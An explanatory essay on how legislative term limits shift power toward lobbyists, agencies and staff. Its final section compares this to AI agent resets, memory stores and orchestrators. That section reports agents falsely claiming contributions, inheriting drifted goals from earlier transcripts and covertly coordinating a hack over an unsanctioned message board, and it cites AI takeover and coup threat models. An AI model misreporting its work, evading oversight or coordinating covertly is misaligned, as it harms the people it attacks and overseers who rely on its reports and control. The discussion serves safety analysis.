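In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (2022), Fouirnaies and Hall tested this with records from states with term limits. They compared how legislators' behavior changed when they could no longer run for reelection with how their colleagues' behavior changed over the same period. Members in their final term sponsored fewer bills, got less done on committees and missed more votes. Strickland and Crosson also cite a 2018 study by Titiunik and Feher, based on a natural experiment in the Arkansas Senate, as evidence that legislators under term limits put less effort into policy.

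Comparing the same member at different times is a good way to separate effort from knowledge. A member usually knows more in the last term than in the one before, so inexperience can't explain why they do less in the last term. Some of the decline may come from time spent campaigning for another office, but the effect on a committee's bills is similar whether its members are resting or campaigning.

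Lobbyists can gain from this. A member who doesn't want to spend a month writing a bill on insurance can accept an insurer's draft. One who skips the hearing misses the consumer group's objections. In a chamber where a bill needs a majority of all members, an absence has the same effect as a vote against it, which helps anyone defending current law.

The member's next job may matter too. Strickland and Crosson cite a finding by the political scientist Lynda Powell that legislators who serve for shorter periods are more likely to expect to become lobbyists. A final-term member with that plan has a reason to please possible employers, and voters can no longer counter it by threatening to vote the member out. The hope of a job can influence the member's behavior in office even if clients turn out to value former members less than expected.

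Less effort from members in their final terms can also make a lobbyist's job harder. An interest group that wants a new law needs a sponsor who will answer questions, negotiate amendments and keep asking colleagues for votes. A member who has lost interest will do this badly. Final terms therefore probably help lobbyists who want to block a bill more than those who want to pass one, unless those who want to pass it can write the bill themselves and recruit a more energetic sponsor.

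Fouirnaies and Hall also found little evidence that final-term members shifted their ideological positions. This counts against the idea that lobbyists gain control of members as soon as voters can no longer reelect them. Members might still do lobbyists smaller favors, because an exemption for one company in a long tax bill would barely affect a member's overall voting record.

### Little evidence on bills written by interest groups

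There is no solid evidence that term limits made bills written by interest groups more likely to pass. Critics often claim that limits make it easier for these groups to write laws, which is a reasonable prediction because new members have little experience drafting bills and members in their final term have little reason to draft them.

The best-known research on the subject is about legislatures' resources. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the American Legislative Exchange Council, through which businesses and mostly conservative legislators produce model bills for use in many states. His paper *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) argues that legislators are more likely to use these bills when they lack the staff and time to develop their own policies. Legislators in a poorly funded legislature could lack both with or without term limits.

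His argument fits California after Proposition 140, when an Assembly member could no longer ask the Assembly Office of Research for help and so had one more reason to accept a draft from outside. But that would be an effect of the staff cuts, not the term limits.

A test of the effect of term limits themselves would have to measure separately how many bills groups write and how likely those bills are to pass. If groups write 300 of the 1,000 bills in a session and 40% of those pass, groups get 120 laws. If term limits lead members to accept 500 such bills and 40% still pass, groups get 200 laws. Critics could fairly complain about the extra 80 laws, but the cause would be that members introduced more of the groups' bills, not that the legislature approved a larger share of them.

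California's bill records provide a rough check. Cain and Kousser found that committees killed fewer bills after term limits, but the same share of bills overall failed to become law. If half the bills came from interest groups and their success rate rose by ten percentage points, the rate for all other bills would have had to fall by ten points to keep the overall rate unchanged. That could have happened, but the totals don't show that bills in general became easier to pass, which would have helped interest groups along with everyone else.

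Evidence about who asks for a bill is also easy to misread. Agency bill requests come from state departments, not private interest groups, and the requested bills may not become law. Arizona lobbyists' attempts to revive old bills show that they saw an opportunity, but not how often they succeeded.

To test the claim properly, researchers would have to find out who wrote each bill, which is hard because legislators introduce bills under their own names. Software can find text that matches a known model bill, but it will miss a draft that a lobbyist wrote for one state and never published. It may also credit a group with a bill when the group copied its model from an existing law.

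### Which lobbyists gain

Lobbyists who relied on old friendships are the clearest losers by both of Strickland's ways of counting clients. Former legislators lose the most in states with large legislative staffs, where their clients can easily find someone else with inside connections. The changes in contributions are consistent with this, since being close to one powerful leader is worth less when donors no longer favor leaders so heavily.

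Lobbyists who can supply information are the most likely to gain from term limits. An association with its own lawyers and researchers can give a new member a summary of hospital funding and a draft amendment, then do the same for the member's successor six years later, because the knowledge stays with the organization. This is plausible because Michigan's legislators named organized groups among their key sources, but client lists don't show which lobbyists have research staff.

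Having many clients can help or hurt a lobbyist. Lobbyists often built long client lists through friendships, and those lists are shorter under term limits. But the fees from a long list pay for employees who can introduce themselves to 30 or 40 new members after an election, so a firm with these employees could replace lost connections faster than a lobbyist who works alone.

A lobbyist's reputation probably protects their income for longer than it protects their influence, because new legislators have less reason than clients to be impressed by it. Clients can't easily watch a lobbyist at work, and Strickland and Crosson point out that some will keep a familiar one for a while after the lobbyist's connections have weakened.

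## 2012 to 2026: longer limits, more staff and lobbying bans

Several states have tried to counter the effects of term limits, and the measures they chose suggest where people think power went. Legislators who hire their own program evaluators probably believe that agencies have escaped scrutiny. Those who ban former members from lobbying probably believe, or want voters to believe, that a former member's connections are still valuable. As evidence of where power went, these beliefs have the same weakness as the surveys. A shift of influence back after one of these measures would be more convincing, but most of them are too recent to show whether that happens.

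### Twelve years in either chamber

California and Michigan both began with lifetime limits of six years in the lower house and eight in the senate, or 14 in all. Voters replaced these with a single 12-year total in California in 2012 (Proposition 28) and in Michigan in 2022 (Proposal 1). Members can now spend all 12 years in one chamber. Michigan's legislators wanted the change partly to keep more institutional memory in each chamber, according to CSG Midwest.

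The lower house should gain the most from longer limits. In the model chamber from the first section, raising the cap from six years to 12 more than doubles members' average experience, and a Speaker could begin a session with ten years of service instead of four. If inexperience made members depend on lobbyists and the governor, they should now depend less on both.

The senate may lose some experience. Under the old limits, house members had to leave after six years, and those who won a senate seat could stay for another eight. Now they can spend all 12 years allowed in the house. A member who moves after six years has time for only one full senate term, so anyone who wants two must move after four. California's senators had used their greater experience to rewrite Assembly bills, and the 12-year total probably reduces that advantage. The legislature as a whole should still gain experience,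 because California has half as many senators as Assembly members and most members who reached the old Assembly limit could not have moved up.

California's change could also help separate the effects of short careers from those of Proposition 140's staff cuts, because Proposition 28 lengthened service in the Assembly without changing the cap on the legislature's spending. Researchers could repeat Cain and Kousser's budget comparison with recent years. If legislators now change as much of the governor's budget as they did in the 1980s, short careers were probably the main reason they had been changing less. If they still change little, the loss of staff would be a better explanation.

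Longer service also gives lobbyists back some of the time with each member that they lost under term limits. In the model chamber, a lobbyist's relationship with a new member would last about 6.4 years under a 12-year cap, compared with just under four years under a six-year cap.

### Nebraska's voters refuse a third term

Nebraska has only one chamber, so members who reach its two-term limit cannot move to another and must wait four years to return. Voters adopted the limit in 2000 with 55.8% of the vote, and it took effect in 2006, according to Ballotpedia's *Nebraska voters to decide on change to state legislative term limit* (2025).

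Nebraska legislators have twice asked voters to allow them a third term. In 2012, 64.64% voted no (Ballotpedia's *Nebraska Amendment 3, Term Limits Amendment (2012)*). In May 2025, legislators voted 39 to 10 to put the question to voters again, nine votes more than they needed (Nebraska Legislature's *Potential third term for state senators approved*). The sponsor argued that a third term would let members serve when they know the most.

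NewsBreak's returns from November 2026, about four to one against, are a partial count from 10 p.m. on election night. Cohen, in *Nebraska voters rejected two measures to legalize online sports betting*, gives an unofficial total of 752,061 ballots cast in the state, so the partial count covers just under half of them. Supporters got 19% of the counted ballots and would have needed about 78% of the rest to win. The defeat is therefore almost certain, but the final margin could be quite different.

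California's and Michigan's voters accepted longer service in one chamber in measures that also cut the lifetime total from 14 years to 12. Nebraska's proposal only lengthened the limit. Voters may care more about total career length than about time in one chamber. But these are only a few votes, and Michigan's measure also required officials to disclose their finances, which may have attracted support.

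Nebraskans had lived with term limits for 20 years when they voted in 2026. The result shows that they like them, but their legislature could still have lost power to agencies and lobbyists.

### North Dakota's court blocks a change

North Dakota's limit of eight years in each chamber can force members out before they reach eight years, because nobody may begin a term that would take them past the limit. Someone who fills the last two years of another member's term and then wins a four-year term must leave after six years, since another term would bring the total to ten. In Nebraska, the same person could serve all ten years, because only service of more than half a term counts as a term (Nebraska Legislature's *LR19CA* (2025)).

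The initiative that created North Dakota's limits also barred the legislature from proposing changes to them, so only a citizens' petition can do that. In 2025 legislators nevertheless proposed a measure that would have allowed four four-year terms in any combination of chambers, stopped counting partial terms and repealed the ban on legislative proposals. The existing limits already allowed 16 years in total, eight in each chamber, so the main effect, as in Michigan, would have been longer service in one chamber.

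Two members of the committee behind the 2022 initiative sued, and the advocacy group U.S. Term Limits paid for the case, according to Dalrymple. KVRR's *North Dakota Supreme Court weighs potential statewide vote on term limits change* (2026) reports that at the April 2026 hearing, the legislature's lawyer pointed out that the measure would also repeal the ban. If voters approved it, he argued, nothing in the constitution would prevent the new limits. The blog watchingnd, which is critical of the legislature, quotes a justice who asked whether this reading would leave the ban with no effect, since legislators could always attach a repeal to any change they wanted.

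In June, the court ruled unanimously against the legislature in *Bjerke, et al. v. North Dakota Legislative Assembly, et al* (2026). Chief Justice Fair McEvers explained that North Dakota's courts don't judge whether a measure's content is constitutional until voters have approved it, but they can decide beforehand whether the legislature had the right to propose it. The court held that the legislature did not have the right to propose this measure.

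The ruling doesn't prevent longer limits, but someone outside the legislature would have to organize a petition for them. The groups best able to pay for one include associations that lobby the legislature. The Cato Institute argued in 2003 that lobbyists help fund repeal campaigns because limits hurt them. If North Dakota's associations don't try to change the limits after working with the new members, that would be evidence against Cato's argument, at least in a small state.

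### What North Dakota's legislators expect

North Dakota's limits have not yet forced anyone out. Garty and colleagues cite projections that they will affect 34% of sitting legislators in 2028 and 51% in 2030. In a legislature of 141 members, that is about 48 and 72 people. *State lawmakers select consultant for term limits study after questioning its need* (Achterling, 2025) gave an earlier estimate of up to 69 members in 2028 and up to 72 more in 2030. The matching figures for 2030 suggest that the two percentages count different people. If so, limits could remove about 85% of today's members within two elections.

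Some legislators thought the consultants' study, which was expected to cost $220,000, was a waste of money. The House minority leader, Zac Ista, said he would learn nothing new about term limits from it. The study does contain little new evidence about who gains power. Its account of other states comes from earlier research, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, and its surveys recorded what respondents expected to happen.

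The consultants surveyed legislators in late 2025, and 86 of the 141 replied. The table gives the share who answered "very significant", the strongest option, to two of the questions, and the share who named each group as the one likely to gain the most. The Legislative Council is the legislature's nonpartisan staff agency.

| Group | Members rely on it to understand issues | Its influence will grow because of limits | It will gain the most |
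|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists and associations | 33% | 62% | 41% |
| Legislative Council | 49% | 50% | 2% |
| Executive branch agencies | 17% | 49% | 42% |
| Legislative leaders | Not asked | 36% | 0% |
| Constituents | 20% | 16% | 10% |

Half the respondents expected nonpartisan staff to gain a great deal of influence, but only about two thought staff would gain the most. Agencies and lobbyists were effectively tied for first. Legislators seem to expect to rely on their own staff and still lose influence to people outside the legislature. The survey didn't ask about partisan staff, who in Ohio gained far more influence than nonpartisan staff.

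These answers resemble what lobbyists in five other states reported in 2001, though the legislators may have been repeating familiar predictions. The consultants had interviewed legislative leaders in seven sessions before the survey, describing the expected effects of limits, including a shift in power, and then asking for reactions. At least 38% of the survey's respondents had served nine years or more, so many were describing the consequences of their own departure.

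The survey will be more useful if somebody repeats it after 2030 with the same questions. Few researchers had asked about influence before other states adopted limits in the 1990s. A record of how much legislators change the governor's budget in the sessions before 2028 would be an even better baseline.

The consultants also surveyed 600 residents in January 2026. Support for legislative term limits was 84% at the start of the survey and 80% at the end. Legislators had suspected that voters thought the 2022 measure applied to Congress, and 40% of respondents believed it did.

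### Does a larger staff help legislators or replace them?

More staff could reduce legislators' dependence on agencies and lobbyists for information. North Dakota has one of the country's smallest legislative staffs, and a plan drawn up before the 2025 session called for 25 new employees in each of the next two two-year budgets. According to April 2026 minutes from North Dakota Legislative Management, legislators approved only the first 25 positions, and the staff director expected to ask for fewer than 25 more in 2027. Garty and colleagues mistakenly write that the legislature approved the full expansion in 2025.

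Ten of the new employees are policy analysts who will permanently staff the committees that examine bills. Until now, the appropriations committees have had fiscal analysts during sessions. When a bill on nursing homes comes up in 2031, an analyst may be the only person in the committee room who remembers what happened to a similar bill in 2027, apart from the lobbyists and agency officials waiting to testify. Four others will evaluate state programs, which should help with the oversight that California's legislators neglected after term limits. By April 2026, the Legislative Council had filled seven of the analyst positions and three of the evaluator ones.

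In Arizona, Missouri and Ohio, nonpartisan staff became busier without gaining much power, which suggests that such employees would mostly strengthen the legislature. But an analyst who works with one committee for 15 years, under a series of chairs who each leave within eight years, may have more influence than a bill drafter. Even an analyst who never recommends anything has to choose which earlier attempts to describe in a short memo, and a new chair might never hear about the others.

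The evaluators' first large project, a study of the state's child care system, should offer some evidence of who gains power. If legislators use it to question the agency and change the program, they will have gained power over the agency. If they adopt every recommendation without discussion, the evaluators will hold much of that power. If nobody reads the study, the agency will be as free as before.

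The consultants also recommended year-round administrative assistants for the majority and minority leaders. Assistants who only manage calendars and letters won't affect who makes decisions, but if they begin to advise new members on how to vote, they will resemble the partisan staff who gained power in other states, and the leaders will probably gain power too.

Staff can preserve institutional memory only if they stay. In April 2026, the Legislative Council had ten vacancies, some in new positions and others from recent departures. The Council is digitizing old documents and has put its research online, sorted by topic. These files remain when an analyst leaves, and members can read them without asking an analyst. But a file on nursing homes is of little use to a member who doesn't know that the legislature has dealt with the issue before.

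### A two-year wait before lobbying

Cooling-off rules make former legislators wait before they can lobby. They are meant to stop members from selling their connections and from doing favors for a possible employer while still in office. At least 38 states have some such restriction, according to *Michigan poised to close ‘revolving door’ for lawmaker lobbyists* (Hermani, 2026). The waits range from six months in Illinois and North Carolina to up to six years in Florida.

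Michigan's earlier rule applied only to legislators who resigned before their terms ended, according to WOWO's *Michigan Lawmakers Approve Lobbying Restrictions That Would Create Two-Year ‘Cooling Off’ Period*. They could not lobby until their terms would have ended. Members who had reached the term limit could become lobbyists at once, since they normally leave at the end of a term.

In July 2026, legislators sent Governor Gretchen Whitmer three bills restricting lobbying, due to take effect in January. She signed the one that makes former legislators wait two years before registering as lobbyists, according to a sponsor's press release (EIN Presswire's *Rep. Mark Tisdel’s revolving door reform signed into law*). She also signed a bill that imposes the same wait on former governors, lieutenant governors and heads of state departments (EIN Presswire's *Martin ethics reform bill signed into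 law*). The third restricts lobbying by sitting legislators.

Term limits already reduce the value of a former member's friendships, because the friends leave too. A two-year wait keeps the former member from lobbying during the first session after leaving. By the second session in the model chamber, former colleagues hold 51% of the seats under a 12-year cap, compared with 26% under a six-year one. Michigan's move to a 12-year total therefore left its former house members with more contacts in the chamber after a two-year wait. This makes the new waiting rule more useful than it would have been before 2022, but two years may not be long enough, since about half the chamber would still know the new lobbyist.

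A long wait combined with a short limit has a much larger effect. Florida limits its legislators to eight consecutive years in each chamber. A former member of a model chamber with that cap would find no former colleagues there after six years away, although some might have moved to the other chamber.

The effect on members still in office may be more important. A legislator in a final term who hopes to work for an insurer has less reason to please the company if the job can't begin for two years. But the company could hire the former member in another role and have a registered lobbyist contact legislators. The bills, as their sponsors describe them, also don't cover legislative aides. Strickland's work on former legislators suggested that clients in states with large staffs can hire former aides instead, so a ban on former members may lead more clients to do that.

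Opponents objected that the ban removes former members' knowledge along with their connections. State Senator Ed McBroom gave the example of a former member with farming experience who could not lobby for the Michigan Farm Bureau. Corwin Smidt, a political scientist at Michigan State University, said the rules keep people with expertise from helping new legislators learn. He also thought the restrictions could face a constitutional challenge.

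The objection has some force in a legislature full of newcomers, but lobbyists represent clients. A former member who works for the Farm Bureau will probably explain farm subsidies well and say less about the case for cutting them. Legislatures could let former members teach newcomers without representing a client, which is one reason to look at mentoring.

### Training and mentoring

Training is meant to teach new members some of what they would otherwise ask a lobbyist. North Dakota leaders told the consultants that the current orientation is too short and impersonal and assumes knowledge that new members lack. State law already requires newly elected school board members and county commissioners to complete training within a year of taking office. Associations of school boards and of counties provide it.

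The consultants asked legislators how much various kinds of help would speed up learning and offset the loss of institutional memory. Between 63% and 65% answered "significant" or "very significant" for a longer and better orientation, a formal mentoring program, year-round staff to assist members and the use of former legislators as mentors. Mock hearings and floor sessions came last, at 44%, but members of the committee that received the report still wanted to hold them for newcomers before the next session.

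These figures show which kinds of help legislators would like, but not whether that help works. A 2006 guide by three organizations of legislators, including the National Conference of State Legislatures, had already drawn on surveys and case studies to recommend better orientation and training. The ratings from Arizona, where new members said staff had taught them more than party leaders had, are somewhat stronger evidence because those members were describing help they had received. But members may value that help and still know too little to question an agency's budget.

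The choice of who trains new legislators also affects who gains influence. Each party in North Dakota has its own materials for mentoring newcomers. A party mentor can explain how to amend a bill while making clear which amendments the leaders dislike. A former member may know more than anyone else about insurance law but also work for an insurer. The consultants recommended full-time nonpartisan training staff, who would have less reason to favor one side.

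More time might help legislators as much as more teaching. North Dakota's legislature meets in regular session every two years, so a member who serves eight years attends only four regular sessions. The consultants suggested annual sessions, or sessions in even-numbered years, which would give members elected in November about a year to prepare instead of about two months. In the survey, 53% of legislators thought annual sessions within the current 80-day limit would help members learn faster, while 28% expected little or no effect and 16% thought they would hurt.

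North Dakota could test mentoring fairly cheaply in 2028, when term limits are likely to bring in at least 48 new members. It could assign mentors to half of them at random and compare how often each group's bills needed correction, or whether members could explain a budget request without the agency's help. With 24 people in each group, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

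## 2012 to 2026: what persists when an AI agent is reset

North Dakota hopes that files and permanent analysts will preserve what its departing legislators know. People who run AI agents face the same problem far more often, because they may reset an agent every hour or half hour. They have to decide what to carry over, where to keep it and who can change it. The memory store, the orchestrator and the operator all remain after a reset, and each affects the next session differently.

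### Why operators reset agents

The practical reason for resets is that long sessions tend to go wrong. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding agents running for 30 hours in a simulated world at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The agents' software summarized the conversation whenever it grew too long for the context window, but after a few hours the agents still did less and often fell into idle loops. Starting a new session every hour helped. The researchers expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at long tasks, so this reason for resets may not last.

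*ADR-001* (2026), a design proposal for Bernstein, a program that runs several coding agents at once, describes a worse case. In an earlier project, 12 agents worked on shared code for about 47 hours. They completed at least 737 tasks, but only three agents were reliable. One agent posted 283 messages, mostly complaints that it had no work, and contributed no code. Another claimed 40 contributions, but only two were real. Instructions never to stop working helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

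The developers concluded that long sessions are inherently unreliable, but a single project can't establish that, especially one with other faults. The agents' instructions compared tasks to food that an agent would die without, which probably explains many of the complaints. The developers also traced some of the freezing to the way agents checked for new tasks in the background. But the MIT agents had quite different instructions and also became idle, so session length probably does matter.

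The other reason for resets is safety. An agent that runs for an hour has less time than one that runs for a month to collect passwords, money or computing power, or to drift from the goal its operator gave it. By 2012, proposals for confining AI systems included resets, according to *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026).

A reset does not change a model's weights, so a tendency to cut corners learned in training returns in every new session. Resources outside the session also remain. If an agent opens a cloud account on Monday and saves the password in a file, Tuesday's session can use the account.

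### One reset, step by step

Cloos and colleagues gave each agent a body on a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. In the main runs, the agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. It received text descriptions of the island and moved its body by typing commands. The researchers set no task. The orchestrator opened each session with the word "Begin" and sent a request to continue whenever the agent stopped.

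Each agent had a folder of files that survived the resets. One file was a diary where the agent added dated entries, each with a one-line summary and a short paragraph of detail. Another file contained techniques and facts, which the agent had instructions to correct whenever it learned something new. The agent could also save other notes and small programs.

Five minutes before the end of each hour, the orchestrator warned the agent that a reset was coming and told it to update its memory files. The agent then wrote down what it had done and learned. On the hour, the session ended and the island returned to its original state, so any towers or drawings disappeared.

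The software then assembled the instructions for the next session. It copied in a description of the agent's character, the entire file of techniques and facts, and the one-line summaries from the diary. It left out the longer diary entries, which the new session could still read by opening the file. Anything the agent had not written down was lost. The orchestrator sent "Begin" again, and the new session had instructions to start by reading its files.

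After 30 hours, the researchers tested how much the files helped. They gave 13 experienced agents and 13 agents with empty memory files an hour for each of four tasks. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the agents with empty files. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the others. Both groups ran on the same model weights, so the difference came from the files.

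The researchers could even remove a single skill. The island starts with enough cubes for only two of these towers, but an agent can make more cubes by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's files, it built an average of two towers instead of six. Its scores on the other three tasks did not change.

Some notes did harm. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. The mistake had survived because the agent took the note as established fact in each new session.

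The notes also affected which activities an agent chose. One agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and it never got onto one in 30 hours. Instead, it drew a figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of each session, it checked its list of the figures it had already made and picked a new one.

### Agents that end after one to three tasks

In the MIT experiment, each session continued from notes the same agent had written. Bernstein's agents leave code and result files behind, but a new agent starts without its predecessor's context.

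Under the design in Bernstein's *ADR-005* (2026), the orchestrator picks one to three related tasks and starts an agent to do them. The agent's prompt contains its role, the tasks, a list of relevant files and instructions for finishing. The agent works in a separate copy of the code, saves its results and ends. If it is still running after 30 minutes, the orchestrator stops it and puts the unfinished tasks back in the queue. The orchestrator then checks the results and decides whether to start another agent.

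The developers considered ending each agent after a single task and gave that option the same score for reliability. They rejected it as the standard method because it would use too many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Each agent uses 3,000 to 5,000 tokens at startup to load its instructions and files. For 737 tasks, the number in the earlier project, startup would use about 2.2 to 3.7 million tokens with one task per agent, compared with about 0.7 to 1.2 million with three.

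Grouping tasks also lets an agent use what it has just learned. After writing a function, for example, it can write the tests without having to work out again what the function should do. But if it misunderstood the function, its tests may repeat the mistake, which a new agent might have noticed.

The time limit can cut these groups short. The developers recommend tasks of 10 to 30 minutes. Three 20-minute tasks would take an hour, so the 30-minute limit would stop the agent halfway through the second, and another agent would have to restart that task without the first agent's context. Operators can lengthen the limit, but that would bring back some of the problems it was meant to prevent.

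The evidence for this design comes mainly from the old project's failures. *ADR-001* proposed a trial with three agents and a target of at least two tasks per agent per hour, up from about 1.3. *ADR-005*, dated the same day, gives no results from such a trial.

### Permissions, passwords and promises

Memory stores often hold more than notes about past work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on everything that lasts between sessions and can affect what an agent does later, including permissions, saved passwords, lists of unfinished tasks, commitments to other people and conditions that will trigger a future action.

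Permissions matter more for control than ordinary memories do. A false note about stacking blocks makes an agent worse at building towers, but an old permission can let it do something that nobody wants anymore. If a manager gives an agent access to a bank account for one purchase and forgets to revoke it, a reset removes the conversation explaining the purchase but leaves the saved login working. The next session may have access to the money without knowing why that access was granted.

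Permissions can also grow. Ding and colleagues describe how a user's preference for fast checkout could, over many conversations, turn into permission to buy things without asking, even if the user never decided to allow this in any one conversation. Withdrawing permission later may not be enough, because a deleted record's content can remain in summaries or search indexes made from it.

Researchers have paid less attention to these problems than to storing and finding information. Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 dealt with how stored information can change, but only 72 dealt with what allows it to influence an action, and 27 offered a way to return to an earlier state. These figures cover research papers, and commercial systems may have better controls.

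Ding and colleagues also consider the objection that such controls are often unnecessary, because many agents serve one trusted user and much of what they store is easy to replace. They answer that controls matter whenever stored information both lasts and has serious consequences. That seems reasonable, since an agent that stores a favorite font needs much less supervision than one that stores a company's bank login.

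### How stored knowledge decays

A memory store can also become less reliable with use. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured this with AgingBench, which runs agents through a series of simulated sessions and asks them about facts from earlier ones. The main tests had 50 sessions in each of six settings, such as research notes and household planning. A program generated the sessions, so the researchers knew when each fact appeared, when it changed and which similar facts an agent might confuse with it.

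In "compression", a system loses detail when it writes or rewrites its memory. In "interference", a fact is still in memory, but similar facts crowd it out. "Revision" failures occur when a fact changes and the agent gives the old version. "Maintenance" failures occur when an event such as a change of model removes facts that the memory had kept.

The table shows the results for five of the ten memory systems when they used the model GPT-6 Luna. Lower figures are better.

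| Memory system | Compression: facts no longer in memory | Interference: fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | Revision: changed facts answered with an old version | Maintenance: extra facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history with a simple search | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summaries | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
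| Consolidated notes | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |
| SimpleMem, which extracts facts and searches them | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |

Keeping the full history avoids losing facts but leaves many outdated versions for the search to find. Consolidated notes usually have the latest version of a fact that changes, but they drop facts that never change. SimpleMem did well in all four columns with this model, but with the older GPT-4o mini it gave an outdated answer for 43% of changed facts.

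Which repair will help depends on which part of the memory system fails. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the system with perfect substitutes. Suppose an agent answers 50% of questions correctly by itself, 80% when a perfect search finds the right items in its store, and 95% when it receives the original passages. Poor searching then accounts for 30 points of lost accuracy, poor note-taking for 15, and poor use of the evidence for five. Using a better model only to read the results could recover at most the last five points.

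The model that writes the memory has much more effect on its contents. Replacing only the writer and keeping the same reader moved most self-rewriting memories toward the level the new model reaches on its own, but barely changed stores with a search function. In the worst case, a memory lost a further 64 percentage points of its stored facts when the model changed. A model that is stronger overall can lose more facts than the one it replaces, so an operator may destroy knowledge by upgrading.

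Users may not notice these losses. As similar facts accumulated, agents that searched the full history rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The test partly encouraged this by asking only for the value. But in a version with practical tasks, such as drafting an email to the user's gym, only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information.

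AgingBench measures accuracy, not control. An agent that uses the wrong address for the gym has made a mistake, but nobody has gained power over the agent. The results still matter for control because agents often act on what they find in memory without checking it, so whoever decides what goes into memory can influence later sessions, by accident or on purpose.

### Goals and messages that outlast a session

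An agent can pick up goals as well as facts from records of earlier work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports tests of agents in a simulated stock-trading job. At every step, an agent chose between two goals, and its instructions made the right choice fairly clear. Newer models consistently followed their instructions in the original version of the test, but they often drifted toward the wrong goal when their context contained the record of an earlier agent that had already done so.

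This weakens the safety argument for resets. Ending a session removes the context in which a goal drifted, but an orchestrator that gives the next agent a transcript may pass on the drifted goal. The wording of the instructions could affect how much agents drifted. How well a model prioritized its operator's instructions was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift.

The tests used the trading job and one similar setting, and agents in real jobs have to balance more than two goals, so it's hard to say how often drift would pass between sessions in practice. An operator can reduce the risk by passing on a list of finished tasks instead of a full transcript, though the next agent may then repeat work that has already failed.

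Agents can also find channels nobody intended them to have. In early runs of the MIT experiment, before the researchers isolated the agents, some agents came across parallel runs and started to interact with them.

In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Redwood Research's summary of OpenAI's account, agents had used such boards in training since May, but this does not establish that any one board outlasted the agents that wrote on it.

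An operator can clear only the channels they know about. Even known channels are hard to close because, as Takashita argues, the channels that carry information past a reset are also the ones an agent uses to do its work. Preventing a coding agent from saving files would stop it from leaving instructions for its successor, but also from delivering code.

### What an orchestrator decides

Stored information affects a session only if it reaches that session, and the orchestrator often controls which information gets there. In Bernstein, it chooses the tasks, lists the files an agent should read and stops agents that run too long. Agents can't send each other messages while they work, so the orchestrator is also the only part of the system that keeps track of every task and result.

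Even a sensible rule for dividing work can affect the outcome. Bernstein's orchestrator groups tasks by type of work and then by where the files are. If a website has a security flaw that involves both its login page and its database, and their files are in different folders, the orchestrator may give the two parts to different agents. Each agent could open the other's files but has little reason to, so both may finish their tasks without finding the flaw.

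Whoever can end a session can also influence its results. If checking a risky change takes 40 minutes, an agent with a 30-minute limit can't finish the check in one session. It may submit the change with less testing, or the task may return to the queue repeatedly. A person has to notice the pattern and raise the limit or divide the task.

This gives an orchestrator more control the more it can choose. Bernstein's orchestrator is ordinary code with no language model. It follows fixed rules, which anyone with access to the code can inspect, so the people who write the rules have most of the control.

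In the earlier project, a language-model agent managed the others. It had more freedom to decide how to distribute the work but was less reliable. When it stopped working, the other agents ran out of tasks. The developers concluded that orchestrators should never be language models, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one project.

An orchestrator that is a language model has its own context window, so its operator also has to decide when to reset it. If the operator replaces the workers every half hour and the orchestrator once a week, the orchestrator receives results from 336 successive generations of workers. If it wrongly concludes on Monday that a repair worked, it can pass that mistake to every agent it starts until Sunday, none of which would have been running when the repair was tested.

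But an orchestrator does not gain control just by outlasting the agents. The MIT orchestrator outlasted every session, yet it assigned no tasks and sent the same few messages each time. It controlled when each session ended, but the agents' own notes had more effect on what the agents did next. An orchestrator gains much more control when it can also choose the tasks or the records a new session receives.

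### What an operator can change

The operator usually has the most control because the operator can change the orchestrator, the memory store, and the agents' instructions and permissions. The MIT researchers wrote the file that described their agents as curious and easily bored, and told the agents not to edit it. They also cut the agents off from the internet and later deleted parts of their memories.

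Editing a memory lets an operator change what an agent can do without retraining the model. In a new session, the agent doesn't remember the old version, so it can't tell that something is missing unless another copy survives. It may still relearn what the operator removed. Two of the MIT agents with empty memory files built more than two towers, which required them to discover within the hour that the rock makes new cubes.

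However, an operator may control only the agents its own organization runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, classifies systems by who governs their agents. An organization that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. When several organizations share a platform under agreed rules, no single organization can change or stop them all. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents.

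A company can stop all its own agents after 30 minutes, but on a shared platform it can't impose that limit on anyone else's agents without an agreement. A strict limit could also put the company at a disadvantage. If it resets its purchasing agent every hour and keeps no record of the negotiations, a supplier's agent may have a complete record of which offers the purchasing agent accepted or refused, while the purchasing agent has none.

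A greater danger is that an operator could use this control against other people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Today, even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas like weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks could let a few people act without that cooperation.

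Resets might make it easier for an operator to hide what a series of orders is for. Officials who receive strange orders can remember them, compare them with what their colleagues were told and work out their purpose. An operator could give each order to a new agent with no record of the others. The agent might still refuse, but it would have to recognize the danger from that order alone.

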